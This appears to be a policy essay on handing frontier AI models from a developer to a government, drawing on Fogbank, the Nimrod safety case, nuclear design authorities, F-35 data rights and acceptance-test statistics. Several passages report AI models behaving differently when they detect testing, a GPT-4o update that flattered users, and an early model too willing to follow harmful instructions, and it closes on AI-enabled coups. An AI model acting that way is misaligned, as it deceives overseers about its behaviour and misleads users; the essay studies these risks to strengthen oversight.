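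These comparisons are less conclusive than they look. The Soviet and British teams also had to produce their own plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The first tests in the overseas programmes that the study covered all seem to have succeeded, so newcomers evidently could recreate the missing skills. The American designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and being seen as indispensable would help protect their jobs. MacKenzie answers that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that the programs were enough.

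The study therefore gives good evidence that a complete written description saves less work than its recipient expects, but it does not show that the work is impossible without the original people. The designers' judgement mattered most for advanced weapons, which worked close to the point of failure, while simpler bombs left more room for error. Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that only a few dozen people in the United States had that judgement in 1995, and that the number was shrinking fast.

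### Fogbank, a material the government had to learn again

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and shut the production buildings in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 for a few more decades of service, which required new Fogbank.

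The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed budgets, project plans and risk assessments, interviewed officials at the laboratories, factories and military commands, and visited three of the factories. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant survived.

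The agency knew this was one of the programme's highest risks and had a sensible plan. It would open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute that was easier to make. But the factory opened about a year late, and managers moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons. They had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests and partly because they were confident they could make Fogbank again, having made it before. An internal review of an earlier warhead had warned against that assumption.

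In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in its final batches. It declared an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which failed, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice so that their skills would not be lost too.

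How much of this was due to lost knowledge is debatable. GAO mainly blamed management, and noted that the year's delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the year's delay in the programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which was arguing against politicians who cited Fogbank as a reason to build new weapons and factories, concluded from the audit that bad planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained people. That reading is fair, but even a well-run programme would have had to set aside two years to relearn what the government had once done routinely. The loss of knowledge left the schedule vulnerable to delays, and managers then used up the time meant to absorb them.

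According to a technical account that Los Alamos later published, the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which a modern cleaning step removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have warned anyone. Experienced staff might still have found the cause sooner, since they knew what good Fogbank was like.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

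On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why. He and a small team spent two years examining more than 30 years of the aircraft's design, maintenance and management. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traced the danger to three changes. The manufacturer fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, added another hot duct connected to it in about 1979, and installed the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Overflow from that equipment was the most likely source of the fuel.

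The Ministry of Defence had a good chance to discover the problem before the accident because it had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This one took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed three organisations.

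| Organisation | Its job | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, successor to the companies that built the aircraft | Identify the hazards and assess them | It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fatal one, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Manage the work, then decide what to do about the remaining hazards | It put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable" |
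| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advise the ministry independently | It approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports |

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the handover of the Nimrod safety case took place in a PowerPoint session. Each organisation involved could assume that another had done the checking. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base knew most about the condition of the aircraft, but they had no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed. Almost everyone involved treated the exercise as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe.

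The Nimrod only partly fits the pattern of builders leaving, because the manufacturer's successor was still under contract and had the fatal hazard on its list, as number H73. The ministry had the relevant fact in writing, but nobody there both understood it well enough to be alarmed and felt responsible for acting on it. Haddon-Cave knew in hindsight which of the many hazards mattered, but it took no hindsight to see that a safety case with 40 per cent of its hazards still open was unfinished.

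Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, concluded that outsourcing can be "corrosive to in-house skills, culture and corporate memory". He thought an organisation that buys in expertise must remain an "intelligent customer", with enough knowledge to question what it is buying. A government department that received a frontier model with extensive safety documents would need the same knowledge to tell whether those documents were any good.

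### What an AI developer's records leave out

A receiving authority could learn a great deal from an AI developer's records. Developers publish most major models with a system card, a report on the tests they ran, the dangers they looked for and the weaknesses they found. Full test results would add the individual prompts and answers behind the published scores. With the model's weights, officials could run any test they liked, study the model's internal workings and train it further.

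Failed training runs are largely missing from these records. The weights are the result of the last run, and officials can't use them to reconstruct the versions that the developer abandoned. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is a rare account of such a failure. Early versions of the model were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set them up. Anthropic traced this partly to accidentally leaving out a set of training data, and largely fixed it before release. An authority that retrained the finished model on its own documents could weaken the model's resistance to harmful instructions without realising how easily that happens. It would know to check for this only because Anthropic had chosen to disclose the problem.

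Developers now record the reasons behind safeguards better than they used to, though unevenly. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for Claude, which explains why the company wants the model to behave in certain ways. But the company said the document was for its general-access models, and that some models trained for specialised uses did not fully fit it. A version built for government, such as Claude Gov, could well be one of those. If so, the authority might be running a different model from the one the published document explains.

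People who don't know why a safeguard exists tend to notice only the problems it causes. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 also increased the number of harmless coding requests that are blocked. An official who inherited the model two years later and whose programmers complained every week might reasonably loosen the filter. That official could look up why it was added, because the dispute over Fable 5 was in the news. Most filters get no news coverage, and the reason for a particular threshold may be recorded only in an old chat between two engineers.

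Test results can also mislead people who did not watch the tests. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent this possibility, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An authority that received only the scores would conclude that the model behaved well. To find the problem, it would have to read the conversations and know what to look for, and the problem would be even harder to find if the model detected tests without mentioning them in its output.

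OpenAI has described a judgement much like the bomb designers'. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. That May, the company reported that its automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and managers released the update.

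The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, and it would not have appeared in a file of test results. But the company overruled those testers even though they were on its staff. So keeping the experts after a transfer would not be enough if officials gave weight only to what the experts could measure.

These examples come from documents that developers chose to publish, so they show what kinds of knowledge tend to go unrecorded but not how much of it does. Developers may keep far better records internally, and they have commercial reasons to publish more about their successes than their mistakes. But people working quickly on a product they will replace within a year have little reason to write for someone reading five years later.

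### The argument that AI is easier to hand over

A sceptic can fairly object that weapons are a poor comparison. Losing the knowledge of how to make Fogbank was a problem because warheads age and more of the material was needed. Model weights do not age and can be copied exactly, so nobody has to relearn how to make a model that already exists.

AI systems are also far easier to test than nuclear weapons. A nuclear test destroyed the weapon and most of the instruments near it, and designers could not put sensors where they most wanted them inside the bomb without stopping it from working. An AI tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times overnight, keep every answer, then change one word and repeat the test. Officials with the developer's test suite could rerun it, compare the results with the published ones, and quickly find out if something had changed. They might gain in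 months the kind of experience that took bomb designers years.

This argument is convincing for a model that does not change, does a settled job and has faults that are already known. A department that used a model only to sort incoming letters, and had the developer's tests for that task, could probably manage quite well after the developer left. If an update to the surrounding software caused trouble, the tests would probably reveal it.

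Rerunning the developer's tests after the handover is a weaker safeguard when the fault is new. A test can reveal only the kinds of fault its author thought to check for, and OpenAI could have rerun its tests on GPT-4o repeatedly without discovering the model's flattery. An exact copy of a test also repeats any mistakes in the original. If a model detects that a test situation is artificial in the developer's laboratory, it will probably do the same in the government's, and the matching scores will seem to confirm the original result.

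The weapons laboratories had a similar problem, even though their simulation programs could be copied perfectly, as model weights can. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different models of an explosion might fit the same test results, and that one of them could be "completely wrong for some other set of circumstances". Nobody knew which circumstances those were. Frontier models are harder to interpret than those programs, which people wrote line by line. A government with copies of the weights and the tests would still need people who could recognise a strange result and work out what to try next.

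The comparison with Fogbank is much closer when the government needs a new model. It might want to remove a fault in the weights or catch up with a rival whose models have improved. It would then need to know how the developer prepared its data, in what order it trained the model, and which attempts failed. The old weights would contain very little of that information. The government can avoid the problem by buying each new version from the developer, as long as both sides are willing. After a break like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, it would have a working copy of the last model but nobody who had trained one like it.

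## Acceptance tests, records and a named design authority

The companies that run nuclear power stations rarely design them. A reactor usually runs for 40 years, sometimes decades longer, so most of its original engineers retire and some of their employers disappear while it is still in use. The nuclear industry therefore expects each operator to name a design authority, a body that understands the whole design and must approve any change affecting safety. A government that takes over an AI model could also name a design authority and adopt the records and tests it needs.

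### The design authority in nuclear power

In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19), its safety advisory group's advice on how operators should keep control of a design. This is a problem from the day a plant opens, because the designers give the operator a safety case, manuals and other documents, but much of the specialised knowledge behind the design stays with them.

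The IAEA report tells the operator to set up a design authority as soon as it takes control of the plant. The authority reviews every design change and must have the power to reject any of them. It also keeps the drawings and calculations up to date, supports research needed to keep design knowledge current, and rebuilds that knowledge if the operator has lost it.

*Design Authority Capability* (2025), written for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists what a design authority must itself know, and the list is nearly the same as the IAEA's. The list begins with "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is". The authority must also know the research behind the design, the design's requirements and limits, the assumptions at each step, and what operating experience implies for the design. It must be able to reproduce the design calculations if necessary,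 though ONR expects it to rely on the designer for most of that work.

No operator knows every component that well. The design authority may therefore assign parts of the plant, such as the reactor or the steam generators, to "responsible designers", usually the companies that supplied them. These companies accept a formal duty to maintain their specialised knowledge, and they can reject changes to the parts assigned to them. The operator must keep responsibility for the plant as a whole. It must know enough to understand the designers' work and how it affects the rest of the plant, and it needs a plan in case one of these companies goes out of business.

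For an AI system, the developer could be the responsible designer for the weights and the training. A design authority inside the government would be responsible for the whole system, including the filters, the surrounding software and the classified tasks that the developer can't see.

Aircraft manufacturers have a bigger role, because they normally stay responsible for an aircraft's design throughout its life. The IAEA's advisers explained that nuclear power differs because plants are often one-off combinations of equipment and site, and because the law usually makes the operator alone liable for an accident. They expected nuclear power to move closer to the aviation model if companies began building many identical reactors. A fault in a commercial AI model's weights is in every customer's copy, much as a design fault is in every aircraft of the same type, and this is a good argument for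 leaving more responsibility with the developer. The argument is weaker for a version trained specially for classified work, which is more like a one-off nuclear plant.

A design authority can fail because it lacks the knowledge the role requires. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* warns that the role may be hard for new or small operators, and for those that bought a finished plant from a single supplier. A defence ministry receiving its first frontier model would be in a similar position. But *Can Systems Engineering Support An Owner-Operator To Be A Design Authority?*, a 2014 conference presentation by Gallagher, McGrogan and colleagues, calls leaving the job to the supplier a high-risk strategy for new and complex programmes. It accepts that an owner probably could not design the system itself, and suggests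 that the owner rely on the supplier's checks only after confirming that they are adequate and that the supplier carries them out.

A design authority can also fail because it answers to the people whose plans it is supposed to question. ONR expects it to be independent of the staff who run the plant, to report to the company's board, and to have formal authority to recommend suspending operations. By the same reasoning, the design authority for an AI system that helps select targets should not report to the commander who wants to use it. Secret programmes can have design authorities too. Britain has separate ones for its nuclear warheads and submarine reactors, and a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence fills the role for several sites.

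A design authority can know only so much about an AI system, because language models are black boxes. The authority could learn why the developer chose its data, training methods and safeguards, and how the model has behaved since. But reproducing the "design calculation" would mean training the model again, at enormous cost, so the authority would have to rely on tests much more than a nuclear design authority does.

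### The intelligent customer

ONR expects an operator that buys in expertise to be what Haddon-Cave called an "intelligent customer". According to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), such a customer knows when it needs work done, can specify the work and set the standard, supervises it, and can decide whether to accept the result. It doesn't have to be able to do the detailed work itself. If a contractor writes its safety case, for example, the operator must be able to challenge the data and assumptions and present the argument to the regulator.

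Inspectors test this mainly by asking the operator to explain how it arrived at its specification, why it chose that contractor, and how it decided the product was good enough. They also look for jobs that only one person is qualified to do, and check whether there is a plan in case that person leaves. The Nimrod project team would have failed this test because it did not read its contractor's reports carefully.

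An inspector could put similar questions to an official who has taken over a language model. To count as an intelligent customer, the official would need to explain, without the developer's help, why the limit for harmful responses is 2 per cent and not 5, which of the department's uses the developer's tests leave out, and what result would make the department send the model back.

ONR accepts that the designer of a new power station will know most about it at first. It expects the operator to plan how much of that knowledge to acquire at each stage, so that the designer's role shrinks as the plant moves from construction into operation. The designer always counts as outside help. Individual contractors can count as part of the operator's own capability only if they train and work under the operator's arrangements. For staff on loan from a parent company, the operator must also ensure that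 they can't all go back and leave it with too few qualified people.

A government should apply the same rule to developer engineers who work at its sites. They may be the best experts it has, but if the developer can recall them at short notice, the government can't count on keeping their expertise. Replacing them is difficult because AI companies want to hire the same people and usually pay much more.

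### The F-35 and missing technical data

Even a skilled owner can't do much without the right information. The US military owns more than 800 F-35 fighter aircraft, made by Lockheed Martin, but lacks much of the technical data that its mechanics need to repair them.

The gap starts with the law on data rights, which GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains. The Pentagon gets unlimited rights to data that a contractor developed entirely with government money, and narrower rights to data developed at private expense. It also gets unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation and maintenance, except for "detailed manufacturing or process data". Officials and contractors often disagree about that exception, because some repairs require such data. A frontier model is normally developed at private expense, and the records of its training look very much like process data, so a government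 that wanted those records would be wise to bargain for them explicitly.

In 2023 GAO quoted F-35 mechanics at one location who had so little technical information that "they do not fully understand the aircraft", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. They often had to ask the contractor's staff for help with jobs they were otherwise qualified to do. Two years later GAO found that mechanics could not repair serious corrosion without contractors, and there were too few contractors to keep up. The data the contractor formally delivered was often out of date, so officials had to pay for access to the contractor's computer systems to see the current version.

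The Pentagon has been slow to fix this. GAO pointed out in 2014 that the F-35 programme had no intellectual property strategy, and the programme did not release one until July 2025. In 2023 GAO recommended working out exactly what data the services needed, what it would cost and when they could get it, but by February 2025 the Pentagon had only partly done so. By March 2026 the Pentagon had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made since 2014 on supporting the F-35, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

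GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Missing data can't explain the whole fall, because the programme also lacks spare parts, some of which factories can't make fast enough. The Pentagon's new support plan adds $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031 but does not solve the data problem, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

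GAO's 2025 audit covered five weapon programmes with known data problems, so they are not a representative sample. But a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes found that half had gaps in data or data rights that made it harder for them to do their own repairs or invite competing bids.

The best time to ask for data is before choosing a supplier. The Army tried for years to buy full rights to the data for its Stryker armoured vehicle and failed. In 2024 it had to give the manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without inviting other bids. When companies bid to fit the Stryker with a new gun system, the Army rated them higher for offering more data rights, and it obtained complete technical data for that system. Asking for too much raises the price or drives bidders away, so a government should decide which AI records it would use.

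The buyer then has to check what arrives. Two officials on the F/A-18 fighter programme sample 5 per cent of the items in each delivery and reject the whole delivery if they find an error. They have rejected about 80 per cent of deliveries because the contractor had wrongly marked the restrictions on the data. Officials on the Stryker programme were not sure whether anybody had reviewed everything the programme received.

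### A handover file for an AI system

A handover file for an AI model should let competent people who have never worked with the model run it, test it and understand its safeguards. The table lists what the file would need to contain and how the receiving authority could check each part.

| Part of the file | What it should contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and running configuration | The weights and their hash, software versions, settings, standing instructions, filters and connected tools | Give both installations the same prompts and compare the answers |
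| Safety case | The uses it covers, the evidence, hazards still open, and changes that would make it invalid | Ask officials who did not write it to defend it |
| Test suites | Every prompt, answer and score, with the scoring rules | Rescore a sample without looking at the original scores |
| Known faults | What triggers each fault, how serious it is and how to work around it | Reproduce several of them |
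| Incident log | What happened, the cause, the repair, and near misses | Follow a few incidents from first report to repair |
| Reasons for each safeguard | The danger it addresses, alternatives that failed, and known side effects | Switch it off in an isolated test copy and see whether the danger appears |
| Named experts | Their subjects, deputies, clearances, response times and fees | Call one without warning |

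The running configuration matters because identical weights can behave differently on two installations. An operator may store the weights with less numerical precision to save memory, change the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary, or cut off long documents at a different point. Any of these changes can alter the rate of harmful responses without changing the model's name.

The list of experts should include the terms on which they will return to help. The developer might promise, for example, that someone who understands the cyber safeguards will answer questions within four hours, for an agreed fee, for two years after the transfer. The government would have to keep that person's clearance active, which normally requires continuing classified work. It should also promise not to punish an expert for an unwelcome answer. Each expert needs a deputy, because a contract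 can require the company to supply somebody qualified but can't make a particular engineer stay in her job.

A file like this can fail even if the developer is honest. It goes out of date with each new version, as the F-35 data did. A complete list of a model's faults would also help attackers, so officials will want to restrict access and may end up keeping it from the engineers who need it. And, like the makers of Fogbank, the developer will not know which of its own habits are worth recording.

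A rehearsal would catch many of these problems. The government could ask a team that has never worked on the model to install it from the file alone, repeat some of the developer's tests, and diagnose a fault that the developer has planted. If the government withheld part of the contract payment until the team succeeded, the developer would have a reason to answer the team's questions while the original engineers were still available.

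### Working through an acceptance test

In a hypothetical acceptance test, the builder gives its model 1,000 prompts and finds 20 harmful responses (2.0 per cent). The receiving authority installs the model on its own machines, gives it 1,000 prompts of the same kind and finds 35 (3.5 per cent). Officials need to know whether the two installations behave differently or the gap is due to chance.

If the two installations behave identically, the best estimate of their shared rate is 55 harmful responses in 2,000, or 2.75 per cent. The standard error measures how much the gap between two such tests typically varies by luck:

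√(0.0275 × 0.9725 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0073

The gap between the rates is 0.015. Dividing it by the standard error gives a z-score of about 2.05, just above the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally use as the threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that threshold, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time.

This result alone is not enough to reject the model. A slightly stricter calculation, which allows for responses coming in whole numbers, gives 1.91, just short of the threshold. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The result still deserves attention, because tests of this size miss a real gap of 1.5 points almost half the time. Each side would need about 1,900 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that size.

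Raw results can give a clearer answer than totals. Suppose both sides used the same 1,000 prompts, and 15 of them produced harmful responses on both installations, five only on the builder's and 20 only on the authority's. Only the 25 prompts with different outcomes help to assess the gap. The score becomes (20 − 5) / √25, or 3.0, and chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000. An authority that received only the builder's total of 20 could not do this calculation.

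The authority should first check the scoring, because its reviewers may be stricter. Each side can score the other's responses without knowing where they came from. If the gap remains, engineers can compare the hashes and then the settings, standing instructions and filters. They can also run the builder's exact configuration on the authority's machines, changing one thing at a time until the gap disappears.

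Somebody also has to read the 35 responses. If most of the extra ones involve long documents, the authority may have found a fault in how its software handles long documents. But officials who compare many categories should expect some false alarms. If they test 20 independent categories at the 5 per cent significance level, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem to differ even when none does. Testing new prompts from that category would show whether the problem is real.

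A perfect test result can mislead officials more easily than a poor one, because it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the authority runs 300 trials and finds no failures. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of passing them all. The authority can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 1 per cent. A department that used the model 10,000 times a day could still have nearly 100 failures daily. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the authority would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

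Even this limit applies only to cases like those in the test. If all 300 trials used short English reports, officials can learn almost nothing from them about how the model handles 400-page files in Arabic. The calculation also requires the trials to be a fair sample of what users will ask, and they aren't when an enemy is searching for a prompt that makes the model fail. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, more trials of the same kind will only make officials more confident in a wrong estimate.

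The authority should set its acceptance limits before it sees any test results. Otherwise a programme manager with a deadline can find a reason to accept a result that should have failed.

### Defence guidance on accepting AI

The Pentagon has advice on much of this. In December 2024 it issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 its research and engineering office published a guidebook on testing them during development. The guidebook treats testing as work that continues throughout a system's life, which suits models that change every few months. But the guidebook is advisory, so a programme can depart from it.

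Other decisions have made thorough acceptance testing harder. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently oversees operational weapons testing by about half, to 46 people. In his January 2026 memorandum on AI, which introduced the "any lawful use" rule, he also told the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the obstacles to faster adoption.

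Thirty days is enough to rerun an existing test suite on a new version that will do the same job. Moving quickly can improve safety if the new version fixes an old fault. But 30 days is very little time to design tests for a new use, watch real analysts try the model, and investigate a gap like the one in the example. A sensible rule would base the deadline on the use, allowing the least time for routine office work and the most for targeting.

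Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and to produce a department-wide assessment framework by June 2027. NSPM-11 set an earlier deadline for standard testing methods. Britain's defence ministry has come closer to naming a responsible person. Its AI rules of November 2024 require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, though these officers may not understand a particular model's design.

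### Handing over in stages

An acceptance test happens at one moment, but a receiving authority takes months to learn to run a system. A staged transfer moves control in steps, each with a condition attached. The US government used a staged transfer between 2014 and 2016 to give up its role in the internet's naming system.

That system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of the system, lists endings such as .org and .uk and shows where to find the computers responsible for each. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, handled requests to change the file under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA authorised each change, and the company Verisign then made it.

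In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role if the internet's users and technical organisations could agree on a plan. The plan had to keep the naming system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who relied on it, keep the internet open, and have broad support. NTIA also ruled out any plan that put a government or an intergovernmental body in its place.

The contract was due to end in September 2015, but the plan was not ready, so NTIA extended the contract by a year. NTIA could have extended it for up to three more years. ICANN submitted the plan in March 2016, and in June NTIA found that it met the conditions.

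While NTIA was reviewing the plan, ICANN and Verisign tested the new process. For 90 days from April 2016, they ran a version without NTIA's approval step in parallel with the existing process and compared the root zone files each produced. They found no unexplained differences. ICANN then set up an affiliate to do the work, with performance targets and a committee of customers to monitor it. Four states asked a federal judge in Texas to stop the transfer, but he refused, and the contract expired that night.

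This case is most useful as an example of a government setting its conditions first and letting the date slip when nobody had met them. The parallel test was also a good idea, but it was much easier than a similar test of an AI model would be, because two root zone files should match exactly, while two copies of a language model can give different but correct answers to the same prompt. The same team did the technical work before and after the naming transfer, so almost all the expertise stayed in place. We can therefore learn from the transfer how to hand over oversight in stages, but little about how to teach a new organisation to do the work.

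The table adapts the method to a government that begins with a developer's service and wants to run the model itself.

| Stage | Who does the work | Condition for moving on | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | The developer's service; the government's copy gets the same prompts, but nobody acts on its answers | No unexplained gap in harmful responses or errors for 90 days | Keep using the service |
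| Supervised use | The government's copy, with developer engineers present | Officials diagnose planted faults without help | Return to the service |
| Use with recall | Government staff, with developer experts on call | Officials test and install a new version largely by themselves | Bring the engineers back |
| Independent use | Government staff alone | None, but regular reviews | Negotiate a new contract |

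The developer can run the first stage with real files only if its service is cleared to handle them. Otherwise both sides would have to use harmless imitations, and the comparison would miss faults that appear only with real files. The stages also take time, and a frontier model may be nearly obsolete by the end. The government could shorten the stages for later versions of the same model, since its staff would have some experience by then, but it should not skip the planted faults.

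### Who should be able to stop a stage

The design authority should be able to stop the next stage on safety grounds, just as its nuclear counterpart can reject a design change. The official in charge of the schedule should not be able to overrule it, but a more senior official could do so with signed, written reasons. In wartime there may be good reasons to accept a model that has failed a condition, but an identifiable person should accept the risk.

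The developer should have a weaker power. Its engineers may be the first to see a fault, but it has a financial interest in remaining necessary. It could be allowed to pause the transfer for, say, ten days by reporting a specific fault, and the design authority would have to reply in writing before the next stage began. The system would keep running during the pause, so the developer would not gain the veto over operations that the Pentagon objects to.

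Commanders see the model's failures first, so they should always be able to stop relying on it and use another method. They should not be able to move the transfer forward themselves, because they also have the strongest reasons to want it done quickly.

Reversing a stage is harder than stopping one. Officials should agree in advance on what triggers a reversal, such as two consecutive tests in which the rate of harmful responses exceeds the limit, and the design authority should be able to order the reversal when a trigger occurs. If the model has already been delivered, the government would stop using its copy and return to the developer's service. It would have to keep paying for that service and the developer's engineers during the early stages, even while it hardly used them, because the developer would otherwise close the service and move the engineers to other work.

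## Oversight of the authority that takes over

A design authority inside the government can stop a reckless programme manager, but both work for the same president. Once the developer has left, anyone else who wants to know how officials use an AI system has to rely on inspectors, legislators, government scientists or judges. Secrecy weakens all of these overseers. Most can ask questions about the system, some can examine it, and very few can force officials to switch it off.

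### Inspectors and testers inside the Pentagon

An inspector general audits and investigates a department from within. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records, interview staff and subpoena contractors, so investigators with security clearances could read the usage logs of a classified model. An inspector general can only recommend changes, though a report might embarrass officials into making them.

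The Secretary of Defense may forbid the department's inspector general from carrying out an investigation that touches on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days. If the Secretary stopped an inquiry into an AI targeting system, for example, Congress would learn that it had been stopped but would not get any findings.

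The president can also dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, including the Pentagon's, without giving either. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

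Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the office's director has reported on whether it works in realistic conditions. The director cannot cancel a programme, but a bad report gives Congress a reason to cancel it.

Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office by half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated the work of the services' own testers and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work probably overlapped, but the services' testers report to the services. The office was overseeing more than 200 programmes at the time, so the cut left it with fewer than one person for every four programmes.

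The production rule also suits aircraft better than software. A department that adds a language model to an existing computer service never reaches a full-production decision and may never create a programme for the director to oversee. If the results are classified, the public version of the director's report omits them.

### Congress, the Commerce Department and the courts

Congress can stop a system by refusing to pay for it. Its committees can subpoena officials, question them in closed sessions, and hear from outside experts at public hearings. The president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gave the Senate testimony on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

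It is much harder for Congress to get expert help with a secret system than with an unclassified one. Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one. For the most sensitive Pentagon programmes, the department may brief only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee. The president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders. Members briefed in these ways normally can't bring a specialist or discuss what they heard with colleagues. A senator who learned in such a briefing that a model gave harmful responses in 3.5 per cent of tests would have to ask the officials running it whether that rate was bad.

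The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. Members very rarely reveal secrets this way, since their colleagues could remove them from the committees that receive secrets.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing group, has the technical staff that committees lack. But it examines models mostly by agreement with developers, and has no general right to enter a Pentagon network to see how officials are using a model. The government's testing framework is also unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how its results compare with the thresholds. *A deal not worth making*, an October 2025 commentary in Transformer, called on Congress to formally authorise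 the centre. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would still belong to the department that restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. Its staff would find it awkward to criticise such a decision.

Judges can order officials to stop only if somebody brings a case and shows harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A traveller whom an AI system had wrongly marked as dangerous would have a similar difficulty. Anthropic could prove much more because officials had put their reasons in writing.

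Even someone who can show harm may not get the evidence. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. A later court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that the report might still have revealed something useful about the aircraft. That court may be right, but the widows could not use the best evidence of a safety fault because the organisation responsible had the right to keep the report secret.

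Judges are similarly reluctant to question clearance decisions, as *Egan* showed.

### The argument that a few officials could abuse their control

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. In the past, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did most of the work of an army and a civil service, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

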